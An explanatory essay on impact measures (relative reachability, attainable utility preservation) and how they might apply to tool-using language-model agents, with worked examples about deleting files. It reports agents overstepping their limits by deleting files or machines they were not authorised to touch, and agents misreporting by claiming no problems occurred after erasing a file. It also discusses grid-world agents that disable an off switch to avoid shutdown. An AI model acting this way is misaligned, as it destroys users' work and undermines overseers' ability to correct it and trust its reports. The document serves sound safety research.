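# What impact measures require of an agent, and what tool-using language models can supply

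## Side-effect penalties and tool-using language-model agents

An impact measure, also called a side-effect penalty, is a number representing how much an AI agent's action changes the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require. An example on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that earns reward for crossing a room. The policy that earns the most reward is to sprint across and leave a huge mess behind.

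Researchers developed the best-known impact measures in the late 2010s for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and tested them mostly in small grid worlds. The agents that millions of people now use are language models that read text and issue commands to ordinary software. Whether the older measures work for these agents depends on what inputs the formulas need and whether the agents can supply them.

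### What a task reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can add a negative reward for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such harm. An objective that covers only part of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and then even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere.

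They had two reasons to look for a general remedy rather than a separate fix for each task. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both leave the furniture standing. Second, unplanned changes are more likely to be bad than good, because the current state may reflect what people want. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans express the same idea by dividing reward into two components, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers usually get the task component roughly right. The environment component is harder because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for it, since it also penalizes changes that everyone would welcome.

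*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a test environment for the problem, a small puzzle like the game Sokoban where the agent can get a box permanently stuck in a corner.

### Why a penalty and not a ban

A rule against all irreversible changes would prevent some unnecessary damage, but it would also rule out tasks that require such changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two examples. In the vase example, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The rule would make the agent take a slightly longer path instead of breaking the vase. In the omelette example, an agent has to make an omelette, which is impossible without breaking eggs. The rule would forbid this task however high the reward for completing it.

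A penalty weighed against the reward can separate the two cases. Suppose reaching B earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and going round the vase takes two extra steps. Suppose also that the penalty is 0.1 for breaking either the vase or the eggs. Going round the vase loses 0.02 points and breaking it loses 0.1, so the best policy is to go round. An omelette worth 1 point still earns 0.9 after the penalty for the eggs, so the best policy is to break them.

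The arithmetic doesn't depend on which change the designer intended. It works because the detour is short and the omelette is valuable. The agent would break the vase if the detour took fifteen steps, and it would never cook if the penalty were 2. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports both failures in grid worlds. Lowering the weight on the penalty brought side effects back in one environment, and at weights above 1 the agent never reached the goal.

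### The general formula

The mathematical setting for these penalties is the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world as far as it affects what can happen next
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the present state and the action are fixed
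- a reward function, which assigns a number to an action in a state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Impact measures add the assumption that the available actions include a no-op, which stands for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

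At each step *t* the agent then receives the total reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The formula compares sₜ₊₁ with a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, which in the best-known versions is a state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

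Lindner and colleagues treat the baseline, the deviation measure d and the weight as three separate design decisions, and most proposals differ only in these choices. Relative reachability (RR), from Krakovna and colleagues, defines d as the average loss in how reachable other states are. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, defines d as the change in how well the agent could pursue a set of goals other than its task.

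### How a language-model agent acts

A language-model agent is a language model plus a program around it, called a harness. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe how the model emits structured requests, called tool calls, and the harness executes them.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that prints a file. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message to the user instead. Every model has a limit on how much text it can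 process at once, so in long sessions Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version.

The model learns about this particular machine only through that text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, accordingly model such agents with a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the world has a full state but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the same formalism and describes the role of memory: each new observation joins the history of the interaction, and the model chooses its next action from that history. The model therefore has only observations of the states that the formula above compares.

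Zhang and colleagues also write down the usual reward for training agents of this kind. It gives a fixed amount for completing the task, optionally smaller amounts for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. This is the same kind of reward the box-moving robot had, and deleting a file that the task never mentioned contributes zero to it.

### Side effects in current agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures what such agents change beyond their task. The benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and a program compares this list with the changes the agent made. Eleven models each attempted every task once. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2%. In a typical case, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage,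 and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. This figure includes 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, where the goal automatically counts as met and any change before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the share is 4.1%. Violations are also defined by permission rather than impact, so a stray comment counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings, whereas an impact measure should distinguish between them.

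Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% involved deletion. Among reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% described a loss that was partly or wholly permanent. Among reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately announced that no problems had occurred. Because people file reports when something goes wrong, these percentages describe the kind of harm but not how often it happens.

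Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on workplace tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and look-alike resources. GPT-6 Astra produced an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from two months earlier. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%. However, every task could be completed safely. OpenAI adds that Astra still sometimes overreaches in simulations of the company's own engineering work, for instance by using privileged access without clear approval.

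### An agent, a log file and a configuration file

A user might tell an agent that has a tool for running shell commands to free disk space in a folder. The folder holds two files. One is a log file of several gigabytes, and a running program keeps adding lines to it. The other is a configuration file of a few kilobytes, which somebody edited by hand and which the program reads whenever it starts. The agent can delete the log file or everything in the folder.

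Both commands complete the task. If the reward is proportional to the space freed, deleting everything scores slightly higher because it frees those few extra kilobytes. The log file corresponds to the eggs, since freeing space requires deleting something, and the configuration file corresponds to the vase.

Before acting, the agent may list the folder's contents, but the listing shows only the two files' names, sizes and dates. It does not show whether a copy of the configuration file exists elsewhere or which program depends on it. The agent learns even less after the deletion, because a successful delete command normally prints nothing, whichever file was deleted. The damage appears when the program next starts, perhaps days after the agent has finished.

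Similar cases have happened in practice, on a larger scale. According to OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), Google's coding agent wiped a photographer's whole D drive during a programming session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them may have been lost.

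In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In the most common case, the model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, in order to set up a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake. Lindner and colleagues' analysis does not cover such mistakes, because it is confined to side effects that would remain even if the agent had the best possible policy for its reward. A penalty computed from what the model meant the command to do would have been near zero, even though the user lost their files.

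### What the formula requires

To compute an impact penalty for the agent in the folder, and to make the result count, a designer needs five things.

1. A description of the state. The deviation measure compares two states, so something has to record them: the contents of both files, the running program, any backups. The choice of what to record matters a good deal. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. The log file is a fan of this sort, since it grows whether or not the agent does anything.

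2. An estimate of what stays reachable or achievable. RR asks how surely or how quickly the best policy could get to other states, and AUP asks how well the agent could still pursue other goals. In the folder, this means estimating whether anyone could get the configuration file back, and whether the program could still run as its owner set it up.

3. A meaning for inaction. A robot can stand still. The language-model agent's step is a piece of text, and a designer has to decide which text amounts to doing nothing: an empty reply, a harmless command such as listing the folder again, or a closing message that ends the session.

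4. A way to obtain the outcome of the action not taken. Once the agent has deleted both files, the folder with its configuration file intact exists only as a hypothesis, yet the formula needs that folder as the baseline. If the penalty is to stop the deletion, the designer needs the outcome of the deletion as well, before it happens.

5. A place for the penalty to act. In reinforcement learning the number goes into the reward, and training adjusts the policy to it. The agent in the folder has finished its training by the time the user types the request. A penalty could enter earlier, while the developer trains the model. It could enter between the model's proposal of a command and the harness's execution of it, or as a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to leave other things alone.

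## How relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compute a penalty

A simplified version of the folder with the log file and the configuration file is small enough to work out both RR and AUP by hand. Each state is defined only by which files exist, so there are four: both files, only the log, only the configuration file, and an empty folder. The agent starts with both files, and in one step it can delete either file, wipe the folder or do nothing. Deleting the log earns 1 point for the space it frees. The configuration file is about a million times smaller, so deleting it as well adds a millionth of a point.

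### Reachability and unreachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, a paper they later retitled *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over all policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and E is the expected value, since actions can have random results. The maximum selects the best policy for reaching y, whatever the agent's task is. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0.

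The reachability of y from x, written R(x; y), is the value an agent starting at x could obtain if its only reward were 1 point for arriving at y. It therefore follows the same recursion as any other value in reinforcement learning. R(x; y) equals γ times the expected reachability of y from the next state, under the best available action, so computing it requires the reachability of y from each state that could come next.

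As γ approaches 1, the number of steps stops mattering, and reachability becomes the highest probability, under any policy, of ever getting from x to y. This undiscounted version registers only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also registers changes that take time to reverse.

The simplest deviation measure based on R is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the state after the action and s′ is the baseline state. If nobody can restore deleted files, deleting the log makes the baseline state, which has both files, unreachable, so its unreachability is 1. Wiping the folder also gives 1. Because both commands incur the same penalty, the agent prefers to wipe the folder for the extra millionth of a point. If the weight β is large enough, the agent does nothing instead, but no value of β makes it delete only the log.

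### Relative reachability

RR replaces the single question about the baseline state with an average over every state:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. For each y, the formula subtracts the reachability of y from the state after the action from its reachability from the baseline. A positive difference is a loss and adds to the penalty, while the maximum with zero, called truncation, sets any gain to zero. In the folder, with undiscounted reachability and no way to restore files, the terms are as follows.

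| State y | Reachable after doing nothing | Reachable after deleting the log | Reachable after wiping the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both files | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the log | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the configuration file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty folder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **RR** | **0** | **2/4** | **3/4** |

The penalty for wiping the folder is now larger than the penalty for deleting the log by a quarter of β. This difference outweighs the extra millionth of a point once β is above 0.000004. Deleting the log remains better than doing nothing up to β = 2, so any weight in this wide range produces the behavior the user wanted.

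Now suppose a backup of the log exists. After deleting the log, the agent can restore it and from there reach every other state, so deleting the log has an RR of 0. Wiping the folder still loses the two states that contain the configuration file, so its RR is 2/4. Unreachability also distinguishes the commands in this case, with 0 for deleting the log and 1 for wiping the folder. It fails only when the task itself requires something irreversible, as making the omelette does.

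Discounting changes these numbers a little. With γ = 0.9, deleting a log that the agent can restore in one step has an RR of 0.0475, because the states that contain the log are now one step further away. If the log can't be restored, the RR is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475. Krakovna and colleagues obtain the same expression for an agent that breaks one vase in an environment with two.

### Attainable utility preservation

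Turner and colleagues call the goals other than the task auxiliary reward functions, and for each one they use its Q-function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and followed the best policy for goal i from then on. The agent never switches to these goals. They serve only as a test of what it could still achieve. The penalty is

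PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

with the sum running over all the auxiliary goals.

Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the log in the folder exists, and another does the same for the configuration file. Each step's reward depends on the state the agent enters, and the discount factor is 0.9. After a no-op, both files still exist and can be kept, so each Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent deletes the log and nobody can restore it, the Q-value for the log goal falls to 0 while the other stays at 10, so PENALTY is 10. If the agent irreversibly wipes the whole folder, both Q-values fall to 0 and PENALTY is 20.

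These figures depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Had each goal paid 100 points a step, they would be 1,000 and 2,000. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a second quantity, the total the agent could achieve on all auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The reward that the agent finally maximizes is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is a weight with the same role as β. SCALE is 20 here, so the scaled penalty is 0.5 for deleting the log and 1 for wiping the folder.

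If the agent can restore the log one step later, the log goal loses only the one step without the file and is still worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deleting the log then has a scaled penalty of 1/20, or 0.05, and wiping the folder has a penalty of (1 + 10)/20, or 0.55. The penalty grows smoothly with the delay, so if restoring the log took ten steps, the penalty for deleting it would be 0.33.

| Measure | Delete log, no restoring | Wipe folder, no restoring | Delete log, log restorable | Wipe folder, log restorable |
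|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RR, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| RR, γ = 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.7 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| AUP, scaled, γ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

SCALE gives λ a fixed reference point, because an action that ruins every auxiliary goal has a scaled penalty of exactly 1. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so the step into the goal cell earned 1 − λ. That reward is negative when λ is above 1, which is why the agents never reached their goal at those values.

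Dividing by SCALE can change the total penalty for the same damage when the agent splits an action into steps. If the agent empties the folder with two commands instead of one, the penalty for the first deletion is 0.5. Only the configuration goal then has any value left, so SCALE drops from 20 to 10 and the penalty for the second deletion is 1, for a total of 1.5. In an empty folder, SCALE would be zero and the penalty would be undefined. Turner and colleagues avoid this by using this form of SCALE only with rewards that are always positive. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all positive, but it also shrinks the penalties. With 1 point added, the penalty for deleting the log is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

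The designer has to choose λ. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a designer can lower this weight until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough. This works in the folder example, where the agent starts to act as λ falls below 2 and deletes only the log. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP has no principled way of choosing λ to meet a safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will still cause harm. Their objection holds because lowering λ finds the weight at which the agent begins to act, but nothing in the formula ensures that its first actions are harmless.

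### Counting losses or counting all changes

RR ignores gains, while AUP penalizes them as much as losses because it takes the absolute value of each change. Penalizing gains seems strange at first, since a designer would rarely mind if the agent became better able to do what people want.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent could gain by avoiding shutdown. For example, a factory robot might predict that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it cannot achieve any goal, so hiding would improve its prospects on nearly every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on all changes would be large for hiding, while a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

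In one test, the agent could disable an off switch. Agents penalized with relative reachability (RR) or a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) that counted only losses disabled it, but an agent penalized with AUP using the absolute difference did not. Krakovna and colleagues also ran experiments that compared the agent's state with the one that would have resulted if it had never acted. With both RR and the attainable-utility measure, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all differences.

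Krakovna and colleagues also note that a penalty on all differences can obstruct desirable changes. Suppose, in the folder example, that the configuration file is already missing, its backup expires at the end of this step, and the user asks the agent to restore it. Restoring the file cuts off nothing that the agent could have reached by waiting, so undiscounted RR is 0. Under AUP, the configuration goal rises from 0 to 10 while the log goal stays at 10. PENALTY and SCALE are both 10, so the scaled penalty is 1, the same as for wiping the folder.

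With λ below 1, the agent would still rescue the file for a reward of 1 point. But people often ask language-model agents to make new things possible, such as by installing a program or repairing a broken setup, and the absolute difference penalizes the agent for doing so. Truncation avoids this penalty, but it also doesn't protect against an agent that acquires options its users never meant it to have.

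### How closely the two measures are related

RR is nearly a special case of AUP. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, and each goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent arrives in its state, then the best policy for that goal has the value γᴺ. This is the definition of discounted reachability, and the sum over goals becomes a sum over states. Turner and colleagues used this to run RR in their experiments. They rewarded the agent for being in each state and capped the resulting Q-values at 1, because an agent that stays in a state would otherwise collect the reward repeatedly.

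The remaining differences are that RR ignores gains and divides by the number of states, while AUP counts gains and divides by SCALE. Lindner and colleagues write both measures as one expression, a weighted sum of f(V(s′) − V(s)) over several sources of value V. It gives RR when V measures reachability and f is truncation, and AUP when V measures value for arbitrary goals and f is the absolute value.

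A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), replaces the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to complete a possible future task, where each task is to reach some state. Suppose the agent needs n steps to reach that state, and an agent that had done nothing since the beginning would need m. In a world without randomness, the bonus for that task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. The RR loss for the same state is γᵐ minus that smaller number. Since γᵐ doesn't depend on what the agent does, the behavior that maximizes the bonus also minimizes the loss. The bonus is no easier to compute than the penalty, because both require the same reachabilities.

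AUP with random goals also comes close to counting states. Suppose each auxiliary reward assigns a random number to each of the folder's four states, and the discount factor is close to 1. The best policy is then to go to the state with the highest number and stay there. Each state is equally likely to have the highest number. If nobody can restore files, deleting the log therefore puts the best state out of reach with probability 2/4, and wiping the folder does so with probability 3/4, which are the same as the RR values. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe the practical versions of AUP as sampling the states that RR covers in full.

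Because RR counts states, it barely rises with each further deletion once many files are gone. If files can't be restored, each deletion halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so deleting k files gives an RR of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is 1/2 for one file and 3/4 for two, as before, and 0.999 for ten. Suppose the task is to delete 40 old logs from a folder of 50 files, and the agent could also delete the configuration file. After the 40 deletions, RR is so close to 1 that deleting the configuration file as well adds less than a trillionth. The millionth of a point for the extra space exceeds the added penalty at any penalty weight that still lets the agent do the task.

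AUP with one goal per file does not have this problem. Deleting the 40 logs in one command has a scaled penalty of 40/50, and also deleting the configuration file raises it to 41/50. Each deleted file adds 0.02, whether it is the first or the 41st. For RR, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Both remedies require someone to say what matters, which the plain count of states was meant to avoid.

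### The grid-world experiments

Researchers tested these formulas between 2018 and 2020. The Box test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* provides the clearest comparison of deviation measures. A box stands between the agent and a goal cell. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

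Both paths are strictly irreversible. After the agent pushes the box to the right and back, it stands on the other side of the box and cannot return to the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore the same for both paths, so the agent takes the shorter one. RR penalizes the shorter path more because it leaves the box in a corner, which makes many more states unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the test with three baselines, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scaled them so that 1 stood for the safe path and 0 for the corner. With every baseline, RR and the attainable-utility measure scored close to 1 and unreachability scored 0. The forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* concludes that unreachability's failure comes from the deviation measure and that no choice of baseline can fix it.

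For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance, as measured by the hidden score. Unreachability failed at all eight weights, which makes its failure more convincing. The results for RR and attainable utility show only that a suitable weight exists, and a designer without the hidden score would have to find it another way.

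Turner and colleagues used the same puzzle as one of five levels. They were most surprised that the auxiliary goals needed no information about boxes or corners. In each trial they drew 30 reward functions at random as auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1, and the AUP agent still took the safe path. When they varied the number of reward functions, five were enough to produce this behavior.

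They explain this by correlation between goals. A box stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, so a handful of arbitrary goals will include some of those. Counting states also supports the result. In the two-file folder, wiping everything has about a one in a thousand chance of leaving the best state for each of five random goals within reach. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post about these experiments, raises the worry that an environment with a billion states might need far more than five goals. The off-switch level had only about 19 states. The Box level had many more, and performance fell most there when the researchers used fewer goals. Later experiments in SafeLife, a larger game, succeeded with a single auxiliary goal of a different kind.

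AUP passed all five levels and RR failed two, but this is weak evidence about reachability itself. The RR agent counted only losses and used an older baseline, which led it to put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass all five levels with AUP's baseline and absolute difference. The two teams' separate experiments otherwise gave similar results, which makes the findings more credible for environments of this size.

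### What the experiments supplied

The agents in these tests received several things that a tool-using language model doesn't automatically have.

- **A short list of states.** The original grids had at most 10 by 10 cells. An agent and one box can occupy 100 cells in no more than 9,900 ways, and a program can list them all.
- **Complete tables.** For RR, Krakovna and colleagues stored the reachability of every state from every other. For AUP, Turner and colleagues stored a Q-value for each state and action under each auxiliary goal.
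- **Thousands of practice runs.** The reachability table began with every state marked as unreachable from every other, and each move the agent made allowed the program to correct some entries. Training took 10,000 episodes for RR and 6,000 for AUP, and the environment started afresh each time.
- **A built-in no-op.** *AI Safety Gridworlds* originally had four actions, one for each direction. Turner and colleagues included a fifth that did nothing.

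Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model of the environment to compute what a no-op would lead to.

As the world grows, the tables are the first part of the computation to become impractical. Even if a state records only which files are in a folder, not what they contain, each additional file doubles the number of states. With 50 files there are 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, and RR compares about 10³⁰ pairs of them. A computer that filled in a billion entries per second would need 13 days for the states and 40 trillion years for the pairs.

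In practice, memory ran out much earlier than that. For their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues built puzzles in which an agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. Each coin doubles the number of states, and each box multiplies it by roughly the number of free cells. After a million episodes of training, the exact method avoided all side effects with two boxes and two coins, but it ran out of memory with three of each. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle the larger puzzle, where it reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1. On the Box test, the agent caused 0.22 side effects per episode with the network and none with the exact method.

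Krakovna and colleagues say that exact RR is not tractable beyond grid worlds. Their suggestions include averaging over a set of representative states and using a softer form of reachability, in which the agent gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to y. The log file example would require the softer form even if exact RR were tractable, because a copy from last night's backup lacks today's lines. The exact old state never comes back, although most users would consider the file restored. To use the softer form, somebody has to define a measure of distance between states.

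AUP avoids the pairs because it needs only one Q-function per auxiliary goal. With random goals, each Q-function for the 50-file folder is still a table of at least 10¹⁵ entries. Goals that each concern a single file need far less computation. The value of keeping the configuration file, for example, depends only on that file and on whether anyone can restore it, so the calculation for 41 deletions fits in one line. This shortcut works as long as the files are independent of each other. That assumption already fails for the program that reads the configuration file at startup, because a goal such as keeping the program running depends on several files at once.

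## Whether the agent has a description of the world's state

RR and AUP both take a state as input. In the model that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives the full state at every step. This is easy to arrange in a grid world, where the state consists of the positions of the agent and the boxes. On a computer, somebody first has to decide what the state description should include. The description of the two-file folder recorded only which files exist. A real machine also keeps access times, process numbers and logs of who ran which command, and the penalty depends on whether the description includes them.

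### How the level of detail changes the penalty

Suppose the machine keeps an audit log, a record of tool calls for the security staff, and the state description gains one bit that indicates whether an audit entry exists. Any call sets this bit, even one that only reads a file, and the agent cannot clear it. A no-op isn't a call, so it doesn't change the bit. There are now eight states, since each of the four combinations of files can occur with or without an entry.

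After a no-op, the agent can reach five of the eight states. It can stay where it is, with both files and no entry, or make calls to reach any of the four combinations of files with an entry. The other three states, which have a missing file and no entry, were already unreachable, so the agent can't lose them. If the agent reads a file, it can no longer reach the state with both files and no entry, so undiscounted RR is 1/8. Deleting the log leaves two states within reach, so RR is 3/8, and wiping the folder leaves one, so RR is 4/8.

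| What the description records | Read a file | Delete the log | Wipe the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files exist | 0 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Which files exist, and whether an audit entry exists | 1/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
| Only whether the folder holds more than a gigabyte | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the extra bit, a harmless read carries a penalty of 1/8, the same amount that losing the configuration file adds to the penalty for deleting the log. An agent that reads first and then deletes the log receives a total penalty of 3/8, the same as if it had deleted the log without reading, because the bit is already set when it makes the second call. Reading first does increase the penalty for an agent that then decides to leave everything alone. If the description counted the entries instead, every further read would also add to the penalty.

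Adding a second useless bit, set by the same calls, would double the number of states to sixteen without making any more reachable. All three penalties would halve, so a weight β that suits one description is wrong for another.

Only details that change permanently have this effect. If the extra bit recorded whether a text editor is open, and the agent could open and close the editor freely, the penalties would again be 0, 2/4 and 3/4. But timestamps, counters and log entries never change back, and almost every command on a computer produces them.

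A description that leaves out too much is just as harmful. In the last row of the table, the description records only whether the folder holds more than a gigabyte. Under that description, deleting the log and wiping the folder lead to the same state and receive the same penalty, so the agent wipes the folder to gain an extra millionth of a point.

According to Lindner and colleagues, if the features are too fine and the environment reacts strongly to small actions, nearly everything the agent does looks like a large change, so it does nothing. Once the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty can no longer distinguish real damage from noise. Coarser features help, but Lindner and colleagues give two reasons why they don't fully solve the problem. Small actions can still affect coarse features, such as the weather. A capable system may also predict better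 if it changes its own representation of the world, and the designer then no longer controls the level of detail. The second reason is weaker when ordinary software computes the penalty from files and databases, because engineers choose what that software records.

### Whether attainable utility preservation avoids the choice

Turner has argued that RR has this difficulty and AUP does not. On his account, RR needs a sensible representation of the world's state, a measure of distance between states and some decision about which states matter. AUP needs only a set of goals and a model that predicts what the agent will observe. He illustrates the difference by comparing rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with ruining the planet except for what one person needs to survive. The rotation puts every earlier state out of reach, so it is the larger change when measured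 by counting states, but it makes almost no difference to what the person can achieve.

We can use the audit entry to test the claim. With the two auxiliary goals used earlier, one for keeping each file, AUP's scaled penalties are 0 for reading a file, 0.5 for deleting the log and 1 for wiping the folder, whether or not the description includes the audit bit. This supports Turner, but somebody who already knew that files matter chose those two goals.

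Turner and colleagues define auxiliary rewards as functions of states and actions. Goals that assign each state a random number, as in their experiments, do depend on the audit bit. With a discount factor close to 1, the value of such a goal depends on the highest number among the states still reachable. On average, the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1). A no-op leaves five reachable states and an average value of 5/6 per step, while a read leaves four states and a value of 4/5. Dividing the loss of 1/30 by 5/6 gives a scaled penalty of 0.04 for the read. The same calculation gives 0.2 for deleting the log and 0.4 for wiping the folder. The read now has a penalty, but it is a fifth of the penalty for deleting the log, compared with a third under RR.

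A designer could define the goals on observations instead of states. Under one such goal, the agent might score a point whenever the configuration file's settings appear in the output of a command. However, a model that has already read the file can delete it and still print the settings from its context. The goal stays achievable, so the penalty is zero even though the file is gone.

A commenter on the forum post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* raised the related objection that an agent's utility depends on variables in its model of the world, which need not correspond to anything real. People who believe in ghosts, for example, can care about how happy the ghosts are. Similarly, an agent that deletes a configuration file might wrongly believe that a backup exists. As long as it believes this, keeping a copy of the file still looks achievable after the deletion, and a penalty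 based on the agent's beliefs stays near zero.

AUP requires less than RR because it needs neither a list of all states nor a distance between them. It still needs goals defined over some record of the things users care about, and someone has to choose that record.

### What the model sees and what other software can read

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide the state of a language-model agent into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and software can always restore an earlier version by cutting the text back. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside its context, and software can reverse only some of these, depending on the action. They use the distinction to work out how an agent should respond when a user revises a request halfway through, but it matters equally for an impact penalty.

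A penalty computed from the context alone could go wrong in two ways. If the harness only adds text, no earlier context returns, and reading a file looks as irreversible as deleting one. If cutting the text back counts as an available action, everything looks reversible. Even after the agent wiped the folder, the harness could remove the last few lines, and the context would again list both files. An embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text, has both problems.

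Software outside the model can read much more, and none of this information has to pass through the model's context. A program can list every file in a folder before and after a command and compare the contents. The harness has an exact log of all tool calls. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, each database table has a counter that rises with every row a write adds, changes or removes.

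A log of calls still isn't a description of the state. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated office workflows, pairing a risky run with a harmless one that ends in the same action. In one workflow, a marketing agent sends a campaign draft to an external platform. This is routine unless the draft has picked up internal pricing information at an earlier step, so the risk depends on the state of the draft, which the final action doesn't show.

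Cong and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether the final action in each of 100 risky runs broke company policy. Given only the policy and the action, including its full content, the model detected 9% of the violations. They then also gave it the user's request, the earlier steps, and records such as approvals and sensitivity labels, and had it first use these to reconstruct a fixed set of variables, such as where the data was going and whether anyone had approved it. With these changes, it detected 96% of the violations and correctly allowed 94% of the harmless counterparts. Four other models showed similar gaps between the two conditions.

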